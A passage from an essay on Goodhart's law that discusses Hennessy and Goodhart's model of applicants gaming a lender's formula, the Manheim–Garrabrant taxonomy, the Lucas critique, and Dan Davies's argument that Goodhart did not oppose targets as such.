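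A lender who knows these costs can correct the predictions by subtracting 1 from each. If the cost depends on the percentage by which applicants inflate the input, the lender has to change the weight on the input instead. In general, Hennessy and Goodhart advise the statistician to work out how people would respond to each candidate formula, alter the unmanipulated data to reflect that response, and choose the formula that predicts best on the altered data.

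The applicants still lose, because they all keep paying for a manipulation that no longer deceives the lender. Anyone who stopped inflating would save 0.5 but score 1 point lower. The correction also requires the lender to know the costs. Hennessy and Goodhart mention related work in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the bias completely.

Their model is hard to reconcile with the taxonomy. All applicants inflate the input by the same half point, so its correlation with reliability doesn't change and hasn't collapsed in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Yet this is Goodhart's own model of Goodhart's law, and it begins with the 1975 sentence. It resembles Lucas's inflation example, where the line shifted but kept its slope. The paper cites Lucas but not Manheim and Garrabrant.

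Some recent work combines the two traditions. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) groups Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, as warnings that people change their behaviour once they know how others will judge them. It derives an exact formula for the change and calls the result a "quantitative instance of causal Goodhart". The term "causal Goodhart" comes from the taxonomy, but the idea of calculating people's response and designing the rules around it is closer to Lucas.

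### Was Goodhart against targets?

Dan Davies used a thermostat to argue that the law is about unreliable stand-ins, not targets as such. He gives further evidence in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, noting that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. Goodhart would hardly have helped write a target into law if he believed that every target ruins its measure.

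Davies blames the 1997 sentence for the impression that Goodhart opposed all targets. A vaccination programme can set a target for the number of smallpox cases without making that number a worse measure of smallpox. Davies also considers "teaching to the test" a misleading name for testing the wrong thing. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies adds that a manager who measures something and acts when the figure is unsatisfactory has, in effect, already set a target.

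Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme preserves Davies's distinction better than the 1997 sentence does, because it always separates the goal from the proxy. But one of Davies's readers doubts that the distinction is as sharp as it looks. People can count only the smallpox cases that doctors detect or report, and an official could lower either number by testing less or by frightening the people who send in the reports. Another reader replies that some education can't be tested directly. These are good objections to the idea that a target is safe once it names the right thing, but they don't show that Goodhart opposed targets.

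Manheim points out that a problem can arise before anyone chooses a target, because the people in charge may not agree on what they want. Goodhart and Campbell both assumed that these people know what they want, and the four categories make the same assumption by starting from a single goal *G*. But the members of a committee may want incompatible things from a school, such as good job prospects, curiosity and informed citizens. In that case there may be no measure that correlates with all their goals, and so no correlation for a Goodhart effect to break.
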